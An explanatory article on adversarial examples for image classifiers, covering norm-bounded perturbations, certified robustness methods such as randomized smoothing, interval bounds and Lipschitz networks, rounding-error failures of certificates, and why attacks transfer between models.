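# Certified Lp-norm robustness and resistance to transferred adversarial attacks

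## What are norm-bounded perturbations, certificates and transferred attacks?

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixel values of a picture and outputs one label from a fixed list, such as "panda" or "stop sign". Most classifiers are neural networks trained on large sets of labelled pictures. They do well on ordinary pictures but badly on adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has designed to produce a wrong label, typically by altering a real picture too slightly for a person to notice. Some defences come with a certificate, a proof that no change below a stated size can alter the model's label for a given picture. Attackers often cannot inspect the model they want to fool, so they compute the alteration on another model and rely on it to fool the target as well. This is called a transferred attack.

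The best-known adversarial example is an altered photograph of a panda. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave the original to GoogLeNet, a network that sorts photographs into the ImageNet categories, and it returned the label "panda" with 57.7% confidence. They then moved every colour value up or down by 0.007, choosing each direction to increase the network's error, and GoogLeNet labelled the result "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. A change of 0.007 is about the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record, and Goodfellow adds in *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples* that the picture's 8-bit version does not change at all. The demonstration therefore needed direct access to the numbers entering the network, but slightly larger changes can be stored in a normal file. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025)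 shows a bird that the network VGG-19 labels "robin" with 98.23% confidence but mislabels once its pixels shift by up to four steps out of 255.

### Measuring a perturbation

The perturbation δ = x' − x is the difference between the altered input x' and the original x, a list with one number for each coordinate of the input. An Lp norm turns this list into a single size by raising the absolute changes to the power p, adding them and taking the p-th root. As p goes to infinity, the result approaches the largest absolute change, which is the L∞ norm. The table gives the three common norms for a toy perturbation with three coordinates and for the panda. GoogLeNet's input has 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 coordinates, and each changed by 0.007.

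| Norm | How to compute it | (0.03, −0.04, 0) | Panda |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Add up the absolute changes | 0.07 | about 1,054 |
| L2 | Square the changes, add them, take the square root | 0.05 | about 2.7 |
| L∞ | Take the largest absolute change | 0.04 | 0.007 |

Which perturbation is bigger depends on the norm. The toy change is almost six times the size of the panda's in L∞, but the panda's is about 15,000 times larger in L1. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) notes that an L2 length of 1.0 on an ImageNet picture is enough to change one pixel by the full 255 steps, or 1,000 pixels by 8 steps each. A perturbation of the same length spread evenly over all 150,528 coordinates changes each one by less than one step.

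All inputs within a distance ε of x form a norm ball. The ball is round in L2, but in L∞ it is a cube because each coordinate can change by up to ε independently of the others. In a picture this size, the corners of the cube are 388 times as far from the centre as the middle of each face. Researchers testing a model fix the norm and the largest allowed ε, which is the attacker's budget. For images they usually write the budget in 255ths of the pixel range, as in 4/255 for the robin.

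According to Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, researchers originally restricted perturbations to Lp balls to keep the change imperceptible. Goodfellow and his co-authors had a more specific argument for L∞. An 8-bit file discards detail finer than 1/255 of the pixel range, so a classifier has no good reason to react to changes smaller than that. A ball is also precise, since checking whether ‖δ‖p ≤ ε takes only arithmetic, while whether a person would notice a change depends on the person and on how long they look. Once the ball is fixed, the question of whether it contains an adversarial example has a yes-or-no answer.

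Lp distance matches human perception only loosely. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, point out that shifting an image sideways by one pixel looks subtle to a person but is a large change in any Lp norm. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, concede that the norm-bounded setting is "highly limited" but defend it as a minimum, because a model that fails inside a small ball will almost certainly fail against attackers with more freedom.

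### Failed attacks and proofs

Mangal and colleagues give the standard definition of robustness at a single input. A classifier F is ε-locally robust at x, for a chosen norm, if

for all x' with ‖x' − x‖p ≤ ε, F(x') = F(x).

The definition requires the label to be constant but not necessarily correct, so a classifier that labelled every picture "panda" would satisfy it everywhere. The definition also applies to one input at a time, so robustness at one panda photograph does not imply robustness at another.

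A certificate is a proof that this condition holds for a particular x, norm and ε. The certified radius is the radius of the ball that the proof covers, and it varies from input to input. A model's certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of test inputs that it both classifies correctly and certifies at that radius. One ImageNet classifier that Cohen and colleagues built with randomized smoothing reached 49% at an L2 radius of 0.5. Randomized smoothing labels a picture by majority vote over many noisy copies of it, and its certificates hold with very high probability rather than certainty. The classifier labeled 67% of unaltered pictures correctly, so 18% of pictures had the right label but no certificate at that radius. The method may fail to certify a picture that has no adversarial example within the radius, so a missing certificate does not prove that one exists.

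The easier way to evaluate a model's robustness is to attack it. Researchers run one or more attacks within a budget and report the model's empirical robust accuracy, which is the share of test inputs it still classifies correctly. A failed attack shows only that, as Cohen and colleagues put it, "a specific attack was unable to find any" adversarial perturbation.

Accuracy under random noise is weak evidence of robustness to adversarial examples, because they are rare as well as close to the original inputs. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to images of handwritten digits whose pixels ranged from 0 to 1. People could hardly read the digits, yet the model's accuracy stayed at 51%. Perturbations computed against the model, with a standard deviation of about 0.06, reduced its accuracy to zero.

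Computed attacks can also fail to find adversarial examples that exist. Some defences distort the gradients that attackers follow without removing the adversarial examples, a defect known as gradient masking. Gilmer and colleagues counted 18 published defences that just three follow-up papers had shown to be less robust than first reported. Empirical robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy, while certified accuracy is a lower bound, apart from the small chance of error in a probabilistic certificate. The gap between the two can be wide.

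### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's parameters and can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. The loss measures how wrong the model's output is, and the gradient gives the rate at which the loss rises as each input coordinate increases. The fast gradient sign method, the attack used on the panda, computes the gradient once and moves every coordinate by ε in the direction that raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps, recomputes the gradient each time, and moves the input back into the ball whenever a step leaves it.

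Query-based attackers don't have the model's parameters, but they can submit inputs and adjust them according to the model's outputs. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge et al., 2026) distinguishes attacks that use the model's numerical score for each class from attacks that get only the final label.

In a pure transferred attack, the attacker runs a white-box attack on a surrogate, a model they control, and submits the result unchanged to the target without querying it first. Without feedback from the target, the attack succeeds less often. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) cites earlier work in which only 18% of transferred examples, each aimed at a particular wrong label, succeeded against the commercial service Clarifai. The paper's own query-based method succeeded more than 99% of the time, and 94% of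 the time when it could see only part of the output. The two methods were tested on different targets, so the comparison is rough.

An attacker can also combine queries with transfer. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) asked the target to label a small set of images and trained a surrogate on the answers. They then generated new images by moving the old ones in directions where the surrogate's output was changing, and repeated the cycle with the new images. The target, a network hosted by the company MetaMind, misclassified 84.24% of the adversarial examples they computed on the finished surrogate.

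Anyone with full access to a model can also run all the weaker attacks on it. A model that withstands every white-box attack within a budget therefore also withstands transferred attacks within that budget. Carlini and colleagues stress that resistance to black-box attacks does not imply resistance to white-box ones. An evaluation covers only the attacks that someone ran, so passing one does not show that a model withstands every white-box attack.

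The most successful empirical defence is adversarial training. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, formulated it as choosing the parameters θ that minimise the average, over the training data, of the largest loss that any perturbation δ in the ball can cause. This is written min over θ of E[max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y)], where y is the correct label. In practice, they repeatedly ran PGD against the current model and trained it on the altered images with the correct labels. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, their best network's accuracy was above 89% against the strongest white-box attacks they tried and above 95% against transferred ones. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the figures were 46% and 64%. These results don't prove robustness, because PGD only approximates the inner maximum. When they restarted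 PGD from 100,000 random points around individual test images, it kept reaching nearly the same loss. They took this as evidence that no perturbation in the ball was much worse, but acknowledged that they could not rule it out.

### Early history

Research on adversarial examples has included transfer from the start. Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest perturbation, measured in L2, that would make a network give a picture a label of their choosing, and got AlexNet to label a series of unrelated photographs "ostrich". They also trained two networks of identical design on separate halves of the MNIST training set and computed adversarial examples on the first. The second network misclassified only 5.9% of them, against 2.4% for random noise of similar size. When the researchers enlarged the perturbations from a standard deviation of about 0.06 to 0.1, the second network's error rose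 to 43%, while noise of that size caused only 2.7%. In this first experiment on transfer between training sets, the attack's success therefore depended heavily on the size of the perturbation.

Goodfellow and colleagues then gave a simple explanation of why such small changes work. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, moving each input by ε in the worst direction shifts the output by εmn, so the shift grows with the number of inputs while the L∞ size of the perturbation stays at ε. They also tried an early form of adversarial training on MNIST, which cut a network's error on fast-gradient examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Examples computed on the original, undefended network produced a 19.6% error rate on the defended one, slightly more than the 17.9% from examples computed on the defended network itself. An attacker with full access could have used those same examples,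 so the one-step white-box attack did not find the worst perturbations available.

Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, extended the finding beyond neural networks. They computed adversarial digits on a logistic regression model, a simple linear classifier, using a large perturbation budget of a quarter of the pixel range. A support vector machine misclassified 91.43% of these digits and a decision tree 87.42%. The neural network in the same comparison was much more robust, with error rates between 0.82% and 38.27% depending on the surrogate, the model used to compute the examples. After training a surrogate with 800 queries, the researchers also got Amazon's hosted classifier to mislabel 96.19% of their adversarial inputs and Google's to mislabel 88.94%. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) accordingly asked anyone proposing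 a defence to test the defended model with a powerful attack and to show that strong adversarial examples from an undefended model fail to transfer to it.

### The puzzle

The condition for local robustness covers every x' in the ball, regardless of who computed x' or on which model, so a certificate applies to a transferred example inside the ball exactly as it does to a white-box one. Wang and colleagues computed adversarial examples on a standard network, ResNet-50, with an L∞ budget of 16/255, and passed them to a randomized-smoothing model, the kind that comes with L2 certificates. Nobody disputes the theorem behind those certificates, yet the model's error rate was 26.2% under a basic iterative attack and 69.4% under a recent one called OPS. Some of the lower figure is probably ordinary error, since the count includes pictures that the model would have mislabelled without an attack.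 Ordinary error cannot explain the 43-point difference between the two attacks, because both started from the same pictures.

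## How are certificates computed, and how large are they?

A norm ball contains far too many inputs to test one at a time. At an L∞ radius of 1/255, each of the 150,528 colour values in an ImageNet picture can rise by one step, fall by one step or stay the same, so the ball holds about 3^150,528 different 8-bit pictures. Researchers therefore prove robustness by calculation. Randomized smoothing counts the classifier's predictions on noisy copies of the picture. Interval bound propagation and its refinements track the range of values that each neuron can take, and Lipschitz networks limit how fast the scores can change as the picture changes.

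### Randomized smoothing

Cohen and colleagues start from any classifier f, the base classifier, and build a smoothed classifier g on top of it. To label x, g adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate and returns the label that f is most likely to give to the result:

g(x) = the label c that maximises P(f(x + noise) = c).

Let p be the probability that f gives the winning label to a noisy copy of x. If p is above one half, g returns the same label everywhere within an L2 distance of

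r = σΦ⁻¹(p).

Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, so Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a fraction p of the distribution lies. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and the radius is about 0.64. The noise is much larger than the perturbations the certificate covers. In a picture with 150,528 coordinates, this noise has a typical L2 length of 194, about 300 times the radius.

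The proof bounds how far p can fall when an attacker moves x by δ. The move shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ, and the old and new clouds overlap heavily if δ is short compared with σ. Cohen and colleagues show that the worst possible f has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ, so the cloud moves straight towards the other label. For this f, the probability of the winning label falls from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ), which is above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). Any other f with the same p does at least as well, so the theorem holds for any architecture and training method. The flat-boundary classifier also fails just outside the ball, so nobody can certify a larger ball from p alone. A real network is rarely the worst case, and g may well be robust somewhat beyond the certified radius.

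Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so the certification procedure estimates it. It first runs f on 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the winning label. It then runs f on 100,000 fresh copies, counts how many get that label, and uses the count to compute a lower confidence bound on p, which replaces p in the formula. If about 90,300 of the 100,000 copies get the winning label, the bound is 0.90 and the radius at σ = 0.5 is 0.64. If the procedure uses only 1,000 copies and 903 get that label, the bound drops to 0.87 and the radius to 0.56. If the bound is one half or less, the procedure abstains and returns no radius. Cohen and colleagues set the failure probability α to 0.001, so for each input the procedure has at most a 0.1% chance of returning a radius within which g is not robust.

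Sampling also caps the radius. Even if all n copies get the same label, the true p may be slightly below 1. The best lower bound is α^(1/n), because any smaller p would produce n unanimous votes with a probability below α. For n = 100,000 and α = 0.001, the bound is 0.99993. Since Φ⁻¹(0.99993) is about 3.8, no certificate can exceed about 3.8σ, even for a classifier that gives every input the same label and is therefore robust at any radius. With 10,000 samples, the cap is 3.2σ. A larger σ raises the cap, but the added noise also hides more of the image. Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifier labelled only 44% of unaltered images correctly with σ = 1, against 67% with σ = 0.25.

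The certificate applies to g, an ideal vote over infinitely many copies, but a running system uses only finitely many. The prediction procedure abstains when the votes for the two leading labels are too close, and the chance that it returns a label other than g(x) is at most α. An attacker who stays within the radius is therefore very unlikely to change the label, but might force an abstention by making the vote nearly even. On unaltered ImageNet images, the σ = 0.25 classifier abstained 12% of the time with 100 copies and 1% of the time with 10,000. A prediction from 100 copies took 0.15 seconds, and a certificate took 110 seconds.

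### Interval bounds and relaxations

Interval bound propagation (IBP) gives L∞ certificates for ordinary networks, which alternate linear layers with a simple nonlinear function such as ReLU. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) describe the steps in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*. Each input coordinate x becomes an interval from x − ε to x + ε. A linear layer with weights W and biases b turns intervals with centres μ and half-widths ρ into intervals with centres Wμ + b and half-widths |W|ρ, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. ReLU replaces each end z of an interval with max(0, z). After the last layer, the input has a certificate if the lower end of the correct label's score interval is above the upper end of every other label's.

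A network with one input and two hidden neurons is enough to show where this goes wrong. Let m be the score of the correct label minus the score of its only rival:

u = ReLU(x + 0.5), v = ReLU(x − 0.5), m = u − v + 0.1.

At x = 0 the margin m is 0.6, so the label is correct. Now let x vary by up to ε = 1.

| Quantity | Interval arithmetic | True range |
|---|---|---|
| x | −1 to 1 | −1 to 1 |
| u | 0 to 1.5 | 0 to 1.5 |
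| v | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 |
| u − v | −0.5 to 1.5 | 0 to 1 |
| m | −0.4 to 1.6 | 0.1 to 1.1 |

The computed interval for m includes negative values, so IBP can't certify this input. But u is never smaller than v, so m is at least 0.1 for every x and no adversarial example exists at any radius. The intervals are exact until the subtraction, where interval arithmetic loses the dependence of both neurons on the same x. A margin of −0.4 would require u = 0 and v = 0.5 at the same time, but u is 0 only when x is at most −0.5, and v is 0.5 only at x = 1. In a deep network, such errors build up from layer to layer.

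Convex relaxations keep part of that dependence by bounding each neuron with straight lines. The relaxation is exact for a ReLU whose input is always positive or always negative, because such a ReLU is already a straight line over its input range. It is loose for unstable ReLUs, whose input can have either sign. In the example, v is at most 0.25(x + 1), while u is at least 0 and at least x + 0.5. Under these constraints the smallest possible m is −0.025, at x = −0.5. This is much closer to the true minimum of 0.1, but it gives no certificate because it is still negative.

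Splitting the problem into two cases proves that the input is robust at ε = 1. If x is at most 0.5, v is zero and m is at least 0.1. If x is at least 0.5, both ReLUs have positive inputs, so u − v equals 1 and m equals 1.1. The margin is positive in both cases. Without splitting, IBP certifies this input for radii up to 0.6 and the relaxation for radii up to about 0.93. Splitting into cases this way is called branch and bound. It always reaches the right answer eventually, but every split can double the number of cases.

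### Sound and complete verifiers

A verifier is a program that takes a classifier, an input and a radius and tries to prove robustness. It is sound if it never certifies an input that has an adversarial example within the radius. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, call a verifier complete if it also produces a counterexample whenever the classifier is not robust. IBP and convex relaxations are sound but incomplete, since they can return "unknown". Branch and bound is complete given unlimited time, but complete verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, and the known methods can need exponential time. Researchers usually stop the verifier after 1,000 seconds per image, so branch and bound can also return "unknown".

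A missing certificate can be very uninformative. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) reports on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network that withstood AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks, on 41.99% of test pictures at an L∞ budget of 8/255. α,β-CROWN, a leading complete verifier, ran on ten pictures for up to 1,000 seconds each and verified none of them. The network's true robust accuracy could be close to 42% or far below it.

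Researchers usually have to train a network to be certifiable. Adversarial training minimises a lower bound on the worst loss in the ball, while certified training minimises an upper bound, typically the one from IBP. Tighter relaxations give better bounds for a fixed network but worse results in training. Melis and colleagues cite earlier work that attributes this to the loss becoming discontinuous and hard to optimise.

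The best recent methods combine the two bounds. AD-CERT, by Melis and colleagues, adds a second term to the IBP loss. This term trains the network to give an attacked picture the same label probabilities that an adversarially trained teacher network gives the unaltered one. At 8/255, the network's accuracy was 36.69% under AutoAttack and its certified accuracy was 35.84%, so less than 1% of pictures were classified correctly under attack but not certified. But its accuracy on unaltered pictures was 53.69%, lower than the teacher's 73.55%.

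### Lipschitz networks

A function is L-Lipschitz if moving its input by some distance never moves its output by more than L times that distance. Suppose that a network's vector of scores F is L-Lipschitz in the L2 norm and that label y has the highest score. A perturbation δ moves the score vector by at most L‖δ‖. The most damaging use of that movement is to lower the leading score and raise a rival's by the same amount, L‖δ‖/√2 each, which shrinks the margin between them by √2·L‖δ‖. The label therefore cannot change as long as

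‖δ‖₂ < (F_y − highest other score) / (√2·L).

With L = 1, a margin of 0.2 gives a radius of 0.141, or 36/255, the smallest radius at which researchers usually test these networks. The same argument works for other norms with a different constant (2 for L∞). Computing a certificate takes one run of the network and no sampling.

A good value for L is hard to find. If one layer is L₁-Lipschitz and the next is L₂-Lipschitz, the two together are at most L₁L₂-Lipschitz, so multiplying the constants of all the layers gives a valid bound, but it can be very loose. For example, if one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse, together they change nothing. Their true constant is 1, but the product of their constants is 4. With ten such pairs, the true constant is still 1 but the product exceeds one million, which would make the certified radius a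 million times too small. Scaling down the scores doesn't help, because the margin shrinks by the same factor as L.

Orthogonal layers avoid this. An orthogonal matrix preserves the length of its input, so its Lipschitz constant is exactly 1. A product of orthogonal matrices is also orthogonal, so the product bound equals the true constant for the linear part of the network at any depth. The layers also don't shrink the differences between images, and such shrinking would reduce the network's margins.

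Keeping the matrices orthogonal during training takes a lot of computation, because an ordinary gradient step leaves them no longer orthogonal. Earlier designs rebuilt an orthogonal matrix from unconstrained numbers at each step. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) instead multiply the current matrix by a small rotation, approximated with a few terms of a power series, and remove the accumulated error once per pass through the data. They also replace convolutions, the usual way of combining neighbouring pixels, by shifting some channels directly. They proved that a single-channel convolution with wrap-around edges preserves length only if its kernel has exactly one nonzero weight, equal to 1 or −1, so it can only shift the picture and perhaps flip its sign. These savings in computation let them train networks with up to two billion parameters, while most earlier Lipschitz networks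 had 32 million or fewer.

### Current certified accuracies

The largest LipNeXt model trained for an L2 radius of 36/255 certifies 41.2% of ImageNet pictures, with a clean accuracy (accuracy on unaltered pictures) of 57.0%. The one trained for radius 1 certifies 22.4%, with a clean accuracy of 41.0%. The best earlier Lipschitz result that Hu and colleagues list at radius 1 is 14.2%. On a 400-class subset of ImageNet, quadrupling the width raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%, but going from 64 to 128 layers did not help. On CIFAR-10, larger models overfit until the researchers added synthetic training pictures. A model with 512 million parameters then reached a clean accuracy of 92.7% and certified 81.7% of pictures at 36/255, 68.6% at 72/255 and 55.8% at 108/255.

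Randomized smoothing does much better on ImageNet. Its recent gains come mostly from diffusion models, image generators that have learned to remove noise. A diffusion model first cleans each noisy copy, and an ordinary classifier then labels it. The theorem still applies because the denoiser and the classifier together form a base classifier f. But the denoiser makes mistakes that the classifier wasn't trained to handle. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (*Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, 2025) therefore search for noise that makes the denoised picture especially misleading and train the classifier on the result. They certify 74% of ImageNet pictures at an L2 radius of 0.5, 64% at 1, 40% at 2 and 29% at 3. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues certified 49%, 37%, 19% and 12% at the same radii.

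The new figures come from only 100 test pictures, so the 74% has a margin of error of about nine points. The improvement since 2019 is too large to be chance, but the lead over the strongest previous denoising method is less certain. That lead is six points at radius 0.5 and one point at radius 2. Hedayatnia and colleagues used 10,000 noisy copies per certificate, which caps the radius at 3.2 when σ = 1. A radius of 3 is close to that cap and requires a picture to keep its label in at least 99.87% of noisy copies.

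In *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025) train one network, without a separate denoiser, to represent a picture in nearly the same way at neighbouring noise levels, and then teach it the labels. On ImageNet it beat an earlier diffusion-based method by 5.3% on average and reduced the computation needed for inference by a factor of 85. This saving matters because one of the more computationally demanding diffusion methods took 52 minutes to certify a single ImageNet picture. Hedayatnia and colleagues compared their ImageNet results only with denoising methods, so it is unclear which of the two 2025 approaches is better.

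| Dataset | Norm and radius | Method | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | L2, 36/255 | Lipschitz (Hu and colleagues) | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | L2, 1 | Lipschitz (Hu and colleagues) | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| ImageNet | L2, 1 | Smoothing (Hedayatnia and colleagues) | 79% | 64% |
| ImageNet | L2, 3 | Smoothing (Hedayatnia and colleagues) | 68% | 29% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 108/255 | Lipschitz (Hu and colleagues) | 92.7% | 55.8% |
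| CIFAR-10 | L2, 0.5 | Smoothing (Hedayatnia and colleagues) | 75.2% | 62.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | L∞, 2/255 | AD-CERT (Melis and colleagues) | 79.21% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255 | AD-CERT (Melis and colleagues) | 53.69% | 35.84% |
| TinyImageNet | L∞, 1/255 | AD-CERT (Melis and colleagues) | 40.06% | 28.19% |

The L2 and L∞ rows are not comparable, because a ball of a given radius is far larger in L∞ than in L2.

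At radius 1 on ImageNet, smoothing certifies almost three times as many images as LipNeXt. Hu and colleagues object that smoothing needs thousands of runs of the network per image and that even a 0.1% rate of false certificates is too high for security-critical uses. The first objection is serious. The second is weaker, because the failure probability α can be made much smaller with little loss of radius. With 100,000 samples, lowering α from one in a thousand to one in a million reduces the largest radius that smoothing can certify only from 3.8σ to 3.6σ. But α can never reach zero, so a user who needs certainty has to accept the lower certified accuracy of a deterministic method.

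Progress on L∞ certificates has been slow at the larger radius of 8/255. Kaulen and colleagues retuned several methods and found that plain IBP, the oldest of them, certifies 35.35% of CIFAR-10 images at this radius. AD-CERT, the best method for ReLU networks in the comparison by Melis and colleagues, is only half a percentage point ahead. SortNet, a specialised Lipschitz architecture, reaches 40.39%. Results have improved more at small radii, partly through better tuning. On TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, Kaulen and colleagues improved MTL-IBP, an older method, by about two percentage points just by choosing better training settings, which probably puts it level with AD-CERT or slightly ahead.

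Kaulen and colleagues also report that tuning settings on the test set is common in this field. When they tuned on held-out training images instead, every method's trade-off between clean and certified accuracy got worse. The proofs for individual test images remain valid, but the published percentages overstate what share of new images the same networks would certify.

### Rounding errors

The proofs behind all these methods assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) gives the example of 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³, which comes out as 0 in double precision with downward rounding because the computer cannot store 2⁵³ + 1. Reordering it as 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. A verifier that is sound in exact arithmetic can therefore certify something false about the network as it runs on a computer.

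Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, found such errors in unmodified models. They moved an input towards the decision boundary until it was just inside the certified radius, then tried many neighbouring floating-point values. This produced adversarial examples within the radius in more than 50% of attempts on random linear classifiers, up to 23% on a linear classifier of MNIST digits and up to 15% on an MNIST neural network. These tests measured the length of the perturbation with ordinary software, which introduces its own rounding. With a rigorous upper bound on the length, the attack succeeded less often, but it still sometimes worked. Some of the violations depended on the 13th decimal place. Subtracting a fixed safety margin from the radius is not a reliable fix, because the error grows with the number of inputs and operations, and Jin and colleagues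 could still construct attacks after reducing the radius by 0.1. They propose computing the radius with intervals whose ends always round outwards.

The problem is worse if the attacker supplies the model. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics* (2022) describes simple ways to build models that receive smoothing certificates at chosen points despite nearby adversarial examples. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, found counterexamples even to a formally verified Lipschitz certifier that computes in exact arithmetic, because the certified network still made rounding errors. An attacker who chose the weights could obtain false certificates for ordinary test images at standard radii.

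Both methods can be repaired. The 2022 work on smoothing includes a sound version of the procedure that adds negligible overhead for image classification, and Murray bounds how much the rounded scores can differ from the exact ones anywhere in the ball. For an honestly trained model, the known failures mostly occur in a thin shell at the edge of the ball. Someone who receives a model from an untrusted source can't rely on this unless the certifier accounts for rounding.

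## Why do adversarial examples transfer between models?

A perturbation computed on one network often fools another, even though the two were trained separately and have different parameters. Researchers have attributed this to similar gradients, patterns in the data that both models learn, and decision boundaries that lie close together. These explanations overlap, since models that learn the same patterns tend to have similar gradients and boundaries.

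Published transfer rates are not all comparable. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) considers only inputs that both models label correctly and whose altered versions fool the surrogate, then measures the share of those altered versions that also fool the target. Simpler counts include the target's ordinary errors, which makes their rates higher.

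### Gradient alignment

Let L be the target's loss and L̂ the surrogate's. For a small perturbation δ, the target's loss at the altered input is approximately

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + δ · ∇L(x).

The last term multiplies each coordinate's change by the matching entry of the gradient and adds up the products. An attacker who can't compute ∇L uses the surrogate's gradient instead. With an L2 budget of ε, the best perturbation against the surrogate is δ = ε∇L̂/‖∇L̂‖₂. Substituting this into the last term gives

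rise in the target's loss ≈ ε‖∇L‖₂ cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. A white-box attacker would achieve ε‖∇L‖₂, so cos θ is the fraction of the white-box effect that survives the transfer. If the attacker has an L∞ budget and uses the fast gradient sign method, coordinates where the two gradients have the same sign raise the target's loss, and the others lower it.

Adversarial examples can transfer between two models even when the cosine between the models' gradients is small. Two random directions in the input space of an ImageNet model typically have a cosine of about 0.003. If the two models' gradients have a cosine of 0.1, a transferred perturbation has almost 40 times the effect of random noise of the same length, but it still has to be ten times as long as a white-box perturbation to raise the loss equally.

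Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) derived these formulas in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* and tested them on two tasks, telling handwritten 8s from 9s and detecting Android malware. They trained each type of classifier once with weak and once with strong regularisation, a training penalty that favours smoother functions. For the digits, they trained targets and surrogates on separate sets of 5,900 images. Target-surrogate pairs with better-aligned gradients had a significantly higher ratio of transferred to white-box error, as the formula predicts.

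The size of the target's gradient also mattered. Within each type of classifier, the weakly regularised version had larger gradients and made more errors under attack. This pattern did not hold across types, since the classifier with the largest gradients, a weakly regularised logistic regression, was not the most vulnerable.

Strongly regularised models were better surrogates, even when trained on only a fifth of the surrogate data. Demontis and colleagues attribute this to the shape of the loss. A complex model's loss has many small peaks whose positions depend on its particular training set, and an attack can end up on a peak the target doesn't have. They retrained the surrogates on ten different training sets and found that attacks transferred less well from surrogates whose loss varied more across those sets.

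Attacks also transferred to random forests, which classify by a vote of many decision trees and have no gradients to align. One tree labelled digits by checking whether one pixel was above 0.002, and the attack had raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. An L2 attack changes nearly every pixel, so it is likely to cross a threshold like this in every tree. In the malware task, the attacker could add at most 30 features to a program, and the forests were much harder to fool.

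The neural networks in these digit experiments had only two hidden layers of 50 neurons. *RobustBlack* (2024) reports the cosine similarity between surrogate and target gradients for much larger networks, averaged over 1,000 ImageNet images. The gradients of defended targets aligned better with those of defended surrogates than with those of ordinary ones, even when the architectures were very different.

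*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) gives a theoretical result for two networks that compute the same function with different internal representations. The second network rotates the first's internal representation, and its next layer undoes the rotation. Every attack on the input transfers perfectly between them because they compute the same function. A perturbation added to the internal representation usually does not transfer, because the same vector represents a different change in each network. Experiments on image classifiers showed the same pattern. Two models can therefore share adversarial examples even if their individual neurons do not resemble each other.

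### Shared predictive features

Gradient alignment predicts which attacks will transfer, but it doesn't explain why separately trained models have similar gradients. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues proposed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that the cause is in the data. They define a feature as any function f that turns a picture into a number and has mean zero over the data. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive. A useful feature is non-robust if an attacker can make that average negative by perturbing each picture within the budget. Ordinary training encourages models to use any useful feature, including ones that people can't see. Two models trained on similar data will probably learn many of the same non-robust features, so a perturbation that reverses these features should fool both.

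To test whether such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled. They chose a new class for each CIFAR-10 picture, perturbed the picture slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to that class, and gave it the new label. A picture labelled "cat" might still look like a dog. They then trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on unaltered ones with the correct labels.

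| Training data | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed pictures, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed pictures, new class fixed by the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The 43.7% in the bottom row is the more striking result. If every dog in the training set is labeled "cat", a network that relies on visible shapes will learn to call dogs cats and get almost every test picture wrong. This network did much better, so it must have learned something from the perturbations that also holds for real pictures.

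Ilyas and colleagues then trained five architectures on the fixed-class data. Adversarial examples from the original network more often fooled the architectures that learned more from this data. This is the most direct evidence that shared features cause transfer, but five architectures are a small sample, and some other property could make an architecture both better at learning such patterns and easier to fool.

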